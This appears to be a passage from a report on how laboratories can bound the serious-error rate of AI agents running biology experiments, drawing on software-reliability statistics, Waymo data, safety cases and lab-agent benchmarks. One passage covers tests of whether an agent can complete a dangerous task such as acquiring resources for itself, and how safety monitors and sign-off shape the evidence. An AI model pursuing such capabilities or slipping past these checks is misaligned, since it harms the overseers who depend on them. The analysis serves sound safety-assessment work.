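A run that appears clean may contain an error that the scorers missed. If the people or software scoring the trial catch 70% of serious errors, 2,995 apparently clean runs support an upper limit of only 1 in 700 on the rate of serious errors. The laboratory would need about 4,280 such runs to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the scorers can't detect a certain kind of error at all, such as a wrong label that they also rely on, no number of runs will limit how often it could occur.

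Some runs may also leave too little evidence to judge. Suppose that in ten of the 2,995 runs, nobody can tell whether the heating step killed the bacteria. The laboratory should treat these results as missing data, not as successes. If all ten runs contained serious errors, the upper bound would be about 1 in 180. The laboratory could exclude these runs if the records disappeared for an unrelated reason, such as a full disk, but not if a confused agent failed to record what it had done.

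*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests control software whose inner workings can't be inspected. It counts a trial as a failure if the software breaks a safety rule or doesn't finish the task, so the software can't get a good score by stopping early. For a laboratory, it would be better to record safe stops separately from serious errors, because an agent that stops to ask for help may have done the right thing.

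### Changing the agent during the trial

The bound applies only to the version of the agent that completed the runs. Bhardwaj describes a hypothetical company whose agent sends 93% of customer requests to the right department on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the supplier has updated the language model without notice. If a laboratory's supplier replaced its model every four months, the laboratory would complete about 3,300 runs with each version. Even if a version made no errors in those runs, the laboratory could conclude only that its error rate was below about 1 in 1,100.

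Fixing an error also changes the agent. The new version may be better, but the fix could introduce a different error, so the laboratory can't discard the failure and still count the earlier clean runs. Strictly, it should restart the count from zero.

### The 1993 results

Two papers published in 1993 set out the limits of testing for very reliable software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years of testing with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000. One failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

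Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around this problem. The first was to remove bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, they would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

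The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agreed on. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing can't rule this out for very reliable programs, because two versions that failed together once in 10 million hours would probably not do so in a century of testing.

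Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it work without failure for a time *t*₀. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will work for a further time *t* is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion already completed without one. By the same formula, an agent that has passed the 2,995-run test has only a 23% chance of completing the next 10,000 runs without a serious error. This is less worrying because the interlock is meant to stop most of those errors.

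Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns from fixing bugs. In one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures increased about 3.7-fold while total testing time increased nearly 12-fold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

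A developer's good record helps only modestly. If a development method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, and there was no earlier reason to trust or distrust it, the estimated chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the estimated chance that the next product will fall short is still one in 12.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a short article looking back on their paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that they had meant the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They objected to readers who had taken the paper to rule out any claim below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

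### Testing plans without running them

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely have to act but that engineers can test very quickly. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, it would need only about 16 days of testing to meet their target. They considered this exception irrelevant to flight computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

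The example laboratory carries out only 40 runs a day, but an agent can write plans without waiting for the robots. If each plan took ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent could write 300,000 plans in about 50 hours. Someone would still have to check them. At ten minutes per plan, this would take one person nearly 30 years, about as long as the laboratory would need to perform the runs.

Software could do the checking much faster, but any mistake in it could affect all 300,000 results. In 2011, when faster computers had made huge simulated tests practical, Littlewood and Strigini argued that the main doubt had shifted from the number of tests to whether the simulation and scoring could be trusted. Checking plans also can't reveal physical problems, such as the dense dye that settled at the bottom of the wells in Google's pipetting experiment.

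### What happened with self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

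Showing that the cars were safer than human drivers would be much harder. If they were 20% safer, the company would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it. The company could learn about injuries much sooner, because reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths. Showing that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months.

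The figure of 275 million miles is based on the assumption that the company has no other evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculate that the required distance could be 69 million or 476 million miles, depending on how confident people are in the cars beforehand.

Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the necessary distance in six weeks, and argued that widespread deployment would be the true test. This is largely what happened. By March 2026, Waymo's taxis in several American cities had driven more than 220 million miles without a person at the wheel, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). Waymo reported 45 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death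 than human drivers would have had on the same roads, a reduction of 94%. These figures imply about three crashes instead of 48. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The evidence is weaker for rarer outcomes. Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta (Waymo, 2026), enough to show a statistically significant reduction in injuries and airbag deployments. But a typical driver would be expected to have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, with a 30% chance of having none. Even the whole fleet's 220 million miles fell short of the 275 million needed to assess deaths. At more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed that distance in the summer of 2026. The results also apply only to the roads where the cars drive, which Quartz (2026) notes are urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

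Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that test-driving couldn't settle the question before deployment, but within a decade deployment produced strong evidence about serious injuries. However, passengers and other road users faced the risk while Waymo collected that evidence. Laboratories can avoid much of this risk by keeping human sign-off during the trial and scoring each of the agent's plans before a reviewer corrects it.

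Laboratories can also pool their results. A hundred laboratories like the one in the example would complete 300,000 runs in under four months, compared with 30 years for one laboratory. They would have to use the same version of the agent for similar work and score errors in the same way. Even then, the 300,000 runs might provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent runs, because an agent that misunderstands a common protocol in one laboratory will probably misunderstand it in the other 99.

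## What can support a reliability claim when testing alone cannot?

Testing alone would take the example laboratory 30 years to show that its agent makes a serious error in no more than one run in 100,000. The laboratory could finish sooner if it already had good reason to trust the agent, or if it could learn more from each run. Several methods provide one or the other, but each replaces test runs with an assumption that somebody has to justify.

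### Combining clean runs with prior confidence

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible error rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. Choosing the prior is difficult. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) points out that weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they quickly find out whether they were right. Experts on critical software, by contrast, assess few products and rarely learn the true failure rates.

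Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the expert. The expert might say only that there is a 90% chance that the agent cannot make serious errors in its operating scope. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

Suppose the agent completes *n* clean runs. If it can make serious errors after all, it makes them at some unknown rate *q*. The chance of *n* more clean runs is then:

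[0.9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)²ⁿ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

If *q* is high, the first *n* runs would almost certainly have exposed the problem, and if it is tiny, the next *n* runs will probably be clean too. The worst case is in between, when a faulty agent has about a 49% chance of getting through *n* runs. Even then, the formula gives a 97.4% chance of *n* more clean runs, so the chance is at least that high for any *q*. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, for someone with no prior opinion, gave only 50%.

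After a year of 10,000 runs without a serious error, the example laboratory would therefore have at most a 2.6% chance of one in the following year. A similar worst-case calculation gives an expected number of serious errors of at most 0.04, below the threshold of 0.1. One year of testing would justify one more year of operation, provided the 90% figure is right and the runs are independent.

A pessimistic assumption can lead to an overly optimistic reliability claim. For example, if we assume that a faulty agent fails on every run, a single clean run would prove the agent perfect. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. They also note that small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

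### Where could the 90% come from?

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that support can come from the same organisation's record of similar products that turned out to be free of faults, or from evidence that its checks catch nearly all faults. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records gives a prior of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes and no failures, so a 90% prior would take eight earlier successes.

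A language model has neither kind of support. No supplier can point to eight earlier models known to be incapable of serious errors, and nobody can check a model's weights against a specification the way they can with ordinary code. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests using generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a trained network can do on new data than on its training data. But these bounds apply to the average error, and a low average doesn't rule out a particular dangerous mistake.

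In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, a 2022 paper on self-driving vehicles, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini find it plausible that someone could justify claiming a zero failure probability for a very simple safety monitor in a simple environment. They don't expect anyone to justify that claim for complex control functions that rely on machine learning.

A laboratory should therefore apply the 90% prior to its interlock instead of its agent. It would then be 90% confident that no serious error within the operating scope can get past a working interlock. Engineers could check every line of a program that keeps a cabinet locked until a probe has measured 95°C for ten minutes. The remaining 10% would cover problems such as wrong labels and unforeseen hazards. The laboratory would have to add the risk of broken hardware separately, because the prior covers only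 design mistakes.

A more modest prior would be 90% confidence that the error rate is below some small limit. This is easier to defend, but the simplest version of the calculation can never support a claim stronger than that limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, even a billion error-free runs would support only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Engineers have sometimes been badly wrong about systems they had checked at great expense. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

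As with estimates of outbreak risk, a modest doubt about a system's safety can account for most of its estimated risk. Strigini (2025) calculates that if 10% of newly certified airliner models had an accident every 100 flights, someone boarding a new model would face an accident risk of about 1 in 1,000, however safe the other 90% were. A laboratory that starts out 90% confident that its agent is reliable is in the same position on the first day, so the early runs need human sign-off.

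### Expanding in stages

Clean runs can justify a limited period of further operation, which may produce more clean runs and justify a longer period. Bishop and colleagues calculate how large each step can be. For a 95% chance that the next stage contains no serious error, their results imply:

| Prior confidence that serious errors are impossible | Longest next stage, compared with all clean runs so far | After 1,000 clean runs |
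|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 times | 5,000 runs |
| 90% | 3 times | 3,000 runs |
| 82% | The same | 1,000 runs |
| 50% | One fifth | 200 runs |
| 7% | One twenty-fifth | 40 runs |

With a 90% prior, a laboratory that started with 1,000 clean runs under sign-off could do 3,000 without it, then 12,000. With a 50% prior, the first three stages would be 200, 240 and 288 runs, and the laboratory would need 13 stages to reach a total of 10,000. The chance of a serious error over all stages combined never exceeds 10% with a 90% prior, but it could approach 50% with a 50% prior.

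A stage defined by a number of runs ends sooner when more laboratories join. Suppose the record so far justifies five more runs for each one completed. A fixed group of laboratories that had worked for a year without a failure could continue for five more years. If laboratories had instead been joining at a steady rate from the start and kept doing so, they would complete the permitted runs in about another year and a half.

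This reasoning may also explain how aviation can approve software without measuring its failure rate. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose that strict development gives regulators high confidence that the software has no catastrophic faults. Perhaps 1,000 test flights then add enough evidence to support the first six months of service, when few aircraft of the new type are flying. Failure-free operation in those months supports the next six, when the fleet is larger. They present this as a theory to test, partly by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail.

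The calculation supports the claim only if no serious error occurs, because a single one proves that serious errors are possible. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning sign. The later stages must also resemble the earlier ones. For example, yeast runs without a serious error are poor evidence of how an agent will perform with *Salmonella*.

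### Carrying evidence over to a new version

A supplier that replaces its model every few months has to keep restarting its count of runs without failure. IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safeguards, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) think this wastes useful evidence. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, they show how to count the old version's record if there is good reason to believe the new version is no worse.

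How much the old record counts after a change depends on what changed. If a laboratory keeps the same agent and adds an independent check that can only block actions, the old record should count nearly in full, because almost any error that gets through would also have got through before. A bug fix gives weaker grounds for relying on the old record because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, though a developer's history can show how often. A new model from a better training process gives even weaker grounds, because such models may be better on average but a particular one could be an exception.

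A long record with the old version can eventually weaken the case for the new one. In one example, a company moves a self-driving car to a new city. It is 90% confident that the car meets a very strict safety goal in each city, and 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one. At first, each fatality-free mile in the old city reduces the number of miles needed in the new one. But beyond roughly 500 million miles, more fatality-free miles in the old city weaken the case that the car is safe enough in the new one.

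This happens because such a long record suggests that the car is almost perfect in the old city. The company's stated beliefs allow for a car that is almost perfect there but dangerous in the new city, so the worst-case calculation gives this possibility more and more weight. A laboratory with a million clean runs from an old model would likewise still need to test its replacement.

### Testing hard cases more often

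Most requests to a laboratory agent are easy, so most runs in a random sample test work that is unlikely to go wrong. Suppose 1% of requests involve an ambiguous label, and the agent makes serious errors only on those. A limit of one serious error in 100,000 runs overall is then the same as one in 1,000 runs with ambiguous labels. The laboratory could show that the agent meets this limit with 2,995 clean runs on ambiguous labels instead of about 300,000 ordinary runs.

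The saving depends on serious errors occurring only in the 1% of requests tested. These runs provide no evidence about the other 99%, and a serious error in one in 50,000 of those would break the limit by itself.

A safer approach is to test every kind of request, but test the hard ones more often and correct for this by weighting the results. Each result's weight is the share of that kind of request in real use divided by its share in the test. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

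Suppose *Salmonella* makes up 5% of the laboratory's real runs but half of a 2,000-run test:

| Kind of run | Test runs | Errors | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella* | 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Other | 1,000 | 1 | 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 | 1.9 |

The estimated error rate in real use is 2.9 / 2,000, or about 1 in 690. Without the weights, the estimate would be 11 / 2,000, or about 1 in 180. The test also measures the error rate with *Salmonella* much more precisely than a random sample would, since a random sample would have included only about 100 such runs.

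But the single error in the other runs contributes nearly twice as much to the estimate as all ten *Salmonella* errors. Without that error, the estimate would have been 1 in 2,000. Reducing the share of ordinary runs further would make the estimate depend even more on luck.

The laboratory also has to know how often each kind of request occurs in real use, and the test requests of each kind have to resemble the real ones. If the testers write unusually clear *Salmonella* requests, no weighting will correct the result. Salako and colleagues describe a cruder alternative for when the proportions are uncertain, which is to give harder kinds of request a larger share of the test than they have in real use. If those kinds really are harder, the error rate in real use should be no higher than in the test.

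### Simulations and digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular laboratory, kept up to date with details such as what each rack holds. The agent could run 300,000 experiments in it without using any reagents. If none of them contained a serious error, the agent would appear to meet the threshold.

The real error rate, however, is the rate of errors that the simulation can reproduce plus the rate of those it can't. Google's pipetting simulation did not model how dense dye settles, so it could have run the same dilution a million times without revealing the problem. Only physical runs can set an upper limit on the rate of errors that the simulation can't reproduce. If the laboratory had 2,995 clean physical runs, that limit would be 1 in 1,000, and the 300,000 simulated runs would barely strengthen the overall reliability claim.

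The laboratory can measure how realistic its simulation is by running the same plans in the simulation and on the real equipment, then comparing the results. But even if all 299 plans in such a test gave matching results, the laboratory could conclude only that the two disagree in less than 1% of runs. That limit is 1,000 times the error rate the laboratory wants to rule out. A simulation is therefore much better for finding errors than for proving that they are rare.

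When a reviewer rejects a plan during a trial with human sign-off, nobody sees what would have happened, but a simulation can also estimate it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem with a car that brakes automatically. If no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers can reconstruct what would have happened without braking, but the result depends on their model.

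Poor records can similarly distort a reliability claim. A safety monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real hazard, but some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad find that conclusions drawn from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the analysis seems cautious. A laboratory should record which kind of failure occurred and keep enough information for someone to check this later.

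### Testing parts separately

If an accident requires several things to go wrong, a laboratory could test each one separately and combine the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the combined result depends on what happens between attempts.

Some tests check whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself, so failure is the desired result. In one example, the task has four steps. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 attempts. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%.

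The record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts (185 with a more precise calculation) if the agent starts over after every failure, but for only ten attempts if it keeps its progress.

The difference comes from whether a failure erases the agent's progress. Suppose the agent must pass four steps, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a step on each attempt, and makes 100 attempts in total. If a failure sends it back to the first step, it has to pass all four in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10 billion. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere in the 100 attempts, and the chance is about 1 in 250,000.

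Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues limit the chance of completing a dangerous task, not the chance of an accident, but laboratory accidents can build up in the same way. Suppose an exposure requires three faults, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any run. If every fault disappears after each run, all three occur together about once in a million runs. If they persist unnoticed, like a broken sensor or a wrong freezer label, all three will probably be present within 200 runs. Resetting and checking the equipment between runs could therefore reduce the risk more than improving any single part.

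The calculation also assumes that, regardless of what happened earlier, the agent is no more likely to pass a step in real use than when testers start it at that step. The tests don't check this. The equivalent assumption for a laboratory would be that if an agent handles a heating step well from a fresh start, it handles it equally well after 40 earlier steps and a confusing sample record. As with interlocks, a hidden common cause would also invalidate the calculation.

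### Failures nobody has seen yet

After each failure in a trial, the laboratory can add a safeguard against that failure. It then needs to know how likely the next run is to fail in a new way.

In 1953 the mathematician I.J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Many one-off failures suggest that there are more kinds to find. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If 1,000 runs have produced 12 kinds of failure, five of which happened only once, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 5 in 1,000.

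Developers want to check this estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it is low enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible with an anytime-valid bet like the one for serious errors. The bet loses money when a new kind of failure appears and gains a little when none does. New kinds of failure are common early in a trial and could use up the money, so the method divides it among bets that start at different times. Testing stops when the winnings are large enough, with at most a 5% chance of stopping too early.

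Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge identified the failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. They then repeatedly drew sessions at random and applied the stopping rule. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

When the researchers used a cheaper AI labeller and checked only some of its labels, they needed 896 checked labels instead of 3,045, but the number of sessions they needed rose to 8,943. That might suit a coding company with plenty of recorded sessions, but a laboratory doing 40 runs a day would need nearly eleven months to collect that many.

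A 10% chance of a new kind of failure is 10,000 times the example laboratory's limit for serious errors. Most of the coding failures were probably minor, and a laboratory could choose to count only new kinds of serious error. But even if it saw none, it would need about 300,000 runs to show that the chance of one was below 1 in 100,000. The method's advantage is that failures the laboratory has already dealt with no longer count against the agent, as long as the safeguards against them work.

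The method also treats all new failures alike, whether they waste a plate or release a virus. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to appear in any test could cause unlimited damage. The laboratory has to guard against such events by restricting what the agent can access.

### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

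A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To build one, a team states a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The team must also explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for systems that include machine learning.

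The example laboratory's main claim might be that its agent can inactivate *Salmonella* without sign-off and expose someone no more than once a century. This could rest on three smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent makes a serious error in at most 1 run in 6,000 | A trial with sign-off, plus clean runs from an earlier version |
| The interlock stops 94% of these errors | Tests with deliberate mistakes and harmless samples |
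| One in ten of the remaining errors exposes someone | Experiments with fluorescent dye |

Writing the argument down makes its weak points easier to find. Bloomfield and colleagues ask the people making the argument to list "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might not hold. A defeater may be a reason to doubt the evidence, such as trial requests that were easier than real ones, or a reason to think the claim is false, such as a mislabelled tube that has already got past the interlock. Those making the argument must then answer each defeater or weaken the claim.

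It is much less clear how to calculate the confidence that remains. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this as a research topic and say that assessors will often have to judge whether the remaining doubts are significant. The table's three numbers can be multiplied, but the doubts about them may be connected. For example, if the laboratory has misunderstood how its samples are labelled, both the trial and the interlock tests could be misleading.

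The main criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. The people who write them usually want approval, and they start with the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. Dugway's staff showed a similar bias when they responded to failed tests by irradiating the anthrax again instead of questioning the method. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of safety assessments that were badly wrong despite thorough and costly checks.

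Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the reasons to doubt a case, and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. The laboratory should assign the counter-case to someone who gains nothing from the agent's approval and can see the raw logs, including every rejected plan and abandoned trial.

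## How reliable are today's agents at laboratory work?

The first claim in the example laboratory's safety case is that its agent makes a serious error in at most one run in 6,000. Researchers have tested agents on laboratory work but have not measured this error rate. Some tests show whether a model can recognise a hazard, and others show whether it can write a procedure or a working robot program. Only a few involve real liquids.

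### OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein experiments

The largest physical trial is probably the one in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for cheaper ways to make protein without living cells. The ingredients were an extract of broken-up *E. coli*, DNA that encodes the protein, and a mixture of salts, sugars and other chemicals. GPT-5 chose the recipes, Ginkgo's robots in Boston mixed them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In six months, the robots tested about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The test protein's cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best.

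GPT-5 had a narrower job than the example laboratory's agent. It decided what went into each well, while Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that controlled the robots. Before a plate design went to the robots, software checked its layout, controls, number of repeats, reagents and volumes. Some designs failed, so the researchers had GPT-5 write twice as many as they needed. They don't report in the main text how many failed.

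Two of the 480 plates in the six main rounds had flawed designs, which the researchers discovered only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of buffer to make room for other reagents, so the wells held too much liquid. The researchers then added a check for this. In the other, GPT-5 made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres, and every well contained only glucose and ribose. The software did not catch this error, which is the same kind as writing 20 microlitres instead of 200.

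Two flawed plates in 480 is a rate of about 0.4%, but that counts only the flaws somebody noticed. A plate that makes no protein at all is easy to notice. If a smaller mistake had halved one ingredient, the result would have looked like one of the many poor recipes in a search through 36,000.

People mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and consumables, but they also solved problems that GPT-5 couldn't. In the first round, repeats of the same recipe often gave different results, which GPT-5 noted in its notebook. The staff diluted some stock solutions, changed others that were forming solids, and tested the new ones by hand. The typical variation between repeats then fell to 17%, from more than 40% on some early plates. Later the staff bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested, changed the DNA and improved the cell extract. Six people monitored the robots remotely.

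GPT-5 received records of liquid-handling errors from the fourth round onwards, so someone was logging them. The main text doesn't give the number of errors or how often a person had to step in. It is therefore enough to estimate how often GPT-5's designs were visibly flawed, but not how often the whole system failed.

### Written procedures

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an AI system plans experiments. The system, built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns a request into steps for a liquid-handling robot. The researchers gave it five experiments, ranging from a set of eight calibration samples to timed reactions on two plates, and compared its procedures with ones written by people. The best versions of the system had an F1 score above 0.89 on the difficult multi-step experiments.

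An F1 score combines precision (*P*), the share of the agent's steps that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of the necessary steps that the agent included:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a procedure needs 100 steps and the agent writes 100, of which 89 match, precision and recall are both 0.89, and so is the F1 score. The agent has written 11 wrong steps and left out 11 necessary ones. This could be a very good draft for a chemist to correct, but it has too many errors to send straight to a robot.

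The score is also a poor measure of whether quantities are correct. Panapitiya and colleagues matched steps by action, chemical or setting, and plate, so adding 20 microlitres of a buffer would match a step that called for 200. They measured the vials' final contents separately and found that a model with stronger reasoning reduced errors in the amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. The models they tested, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are far behind those of late 2026, so current agents would probably do better on both measures.

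Some of AutoLabs's design choices should stay useful after its scores are out of date. Its developers found that a model could stop following its instructions during a long conversation, so they added a final check of the whole procedure. They also used ordinary code to turn the finished steps into the robot's instruction file, because code did this reliably and a language model might not. Even with these precautions, the system needs an expert in the loop, according to *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

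### Robot code

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could program a pipetting robot to join pieces of DNA by a standard method. Software checked whether each program ran and whether it used the right reagents, volumes and incubation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got full marks in all ten of their test runs, while GPT-5.4 averaged 73%. Nine human experts averaged 20%.

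The comparison understates how well people perform. The experts were biologists who also knew Python, and several made coding mistakes. A technician doing the same work with a hand pipette would not have to write code. The result shows that models are good at programming this robot, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they are safer than technicians.

Liu and colleagues also tried the task on a real robot, using an older model, o4-mini-high. The model received photographs of the robot's deck, and a person told it which wells held the reagents and DNA. The person then ran the model's program and passed on any error messages. The most common mistakes were wrong names for labware and wrong commands for the gripper, and the model fixed them after receiving the error message once. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the right DNA.

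These mistakes were easy to deal with because the robot refused to start. A program that named a real but wrong well would have run without an error message.

### Noticing that a run has gone wrong

Google's experiments with food dye offer better evidence about errors that don't stop the robot. In the one where dye clung to the pipette tips, one of eight tips seemed to deliver too little, with readings 28% to 47% lower than expected. That tip was accurate. It had stayed dry during mixing, while the other seven had each carried over about 41% too much dye. The agent of Delley and colleagues ruled out the obvious explanation, a faulty tip, by designing a test in which a different tip stayed dry. The apparent fault moved to that tip.

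The agent investigated this well, where many technicians would have replaced the tip and moved on. But it investigated only after the liquid was in the wells. With a live pathogen, too much carry-over could by then have left a sample dangerous.

In another test, agents had to work out which dyes were in unknown mixtures from camera images. One agent's error score rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds because it added dye so concentrated that it overloaded the camera, and used volumes too small for the robot to measure accurately. It identified both problems in its notes, and a second agent that received these notes reached an error score of 58 on a new set of mixtures. But among agents that had only one round each, the error score rose from 142 to 162 after the notes were passed on.

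An agent that learns in this way also changes during a trial. A laboratory that lets its agent keep notes should treat an important new note like any other change to the agent, since the next plan may depend on that note.

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, published in October 2026, describes agents that helped find proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. This is evidence of what the agents can do, but a laboratory would still need to know how often the runs went wrong.

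*Labference* (2026) tested whether a robot's next action depends on what has happened. In its simulated task, an unlabelled sample sits on a scale, and the robot has to add one of four standard weights to reach a target weight. If the scale reads 150 grams and the target is 160, the robot should add the 10-gram weight.

| Controller | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, a model trained to control robots | 20% of 50 attempts | 8 of 50 |
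| GR00T-N1.5, another such model | 18% of 50 attempts | 4 of 50 |
| A system driven by a GPT model | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A random choice of weight would be right 25% of the time, so the two robot models seem to have learned how to move weights but not which one to move. In one attempt, the scale read 170 grams and the target was 180, but π0.5 smoothly added 100 grams. The GPT system always chose the correct weight, and its failures came from weights that slipped or fell.

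When an agent drops a weight, the error is visible, but when it moves the wrong object smoothly, there is no obvious sign of a mistake. A laboratory should therefore record wrong choices separately from handling errors, as *Labference* does.

The GPT system also needed about 30 minutes of computing for each attempt, compared with about 50 seconds of movement. The simulation paused while the system computed, but a real heating block wouldn't.

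### Recognising hazards

An agent can only avoid a hazard it recognises. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise and respond to hazards in 164 tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The models first answered multiple-choice questions about each scene. In a second test, they had to identify what was unsafe, explain the danger and plan what to do. For the more dangerous tasks, the right plan was to stop and alert someone, or to refuse.

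| | People | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0% | 76.4% |
| Overall safety score in the second test | 87.3 | 53.7 |
| Average score for plans | 88.4 | 86.6 |
| Plans that passed | 85.4% | 50.0% |
| More dangerous tasks judged correctly | 94.5% | 67.1% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest overall safety score of the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Gemini 3 Pro was better at judging the more dangerous tasks, but its score of 77.1% was still well below people's.

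On average, GPT-5.2's plans scored almost the same as people's, yet half of GPT-5.2's plans failed. The average can mislead because a plan can earn most of the marks and still leave out a step needed to keep someone safe.

The multiple-choice questions mostly test knowledge and list the possible answers, whereas in a real laboratory the model has to notice the problem first. Sun and colleagues found that results on general multiple-choice safety questions poorly predicted performance in the second test. That performance depended heavily on whether the model saw the unsafe object at all, which is difficult with transparent glassware, for example.

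People also scored higher in this test (94.5%) than the 70% assumed for the example laboratory's reviewers. But hazards were common in the test, and reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

LabSafety Bench, an earlier test with 3,128 questions, covers similar topics without a robot. *Safe-SDL* uses the LabSafety Bench results to argue for independent safeguards, and says that models frequently fail to identify hazards in complex laboratory situations. Neither this finding nor the LABSHIELD scores can be converted into an error rate per run, because hazards are less common in real runs than in test questions. LABSHIELD also draws on chemical safety rules, so a high score doesn't show that a model can determine whether a heating step has killed *Salmonella*.

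### Reliability outside the laboratory

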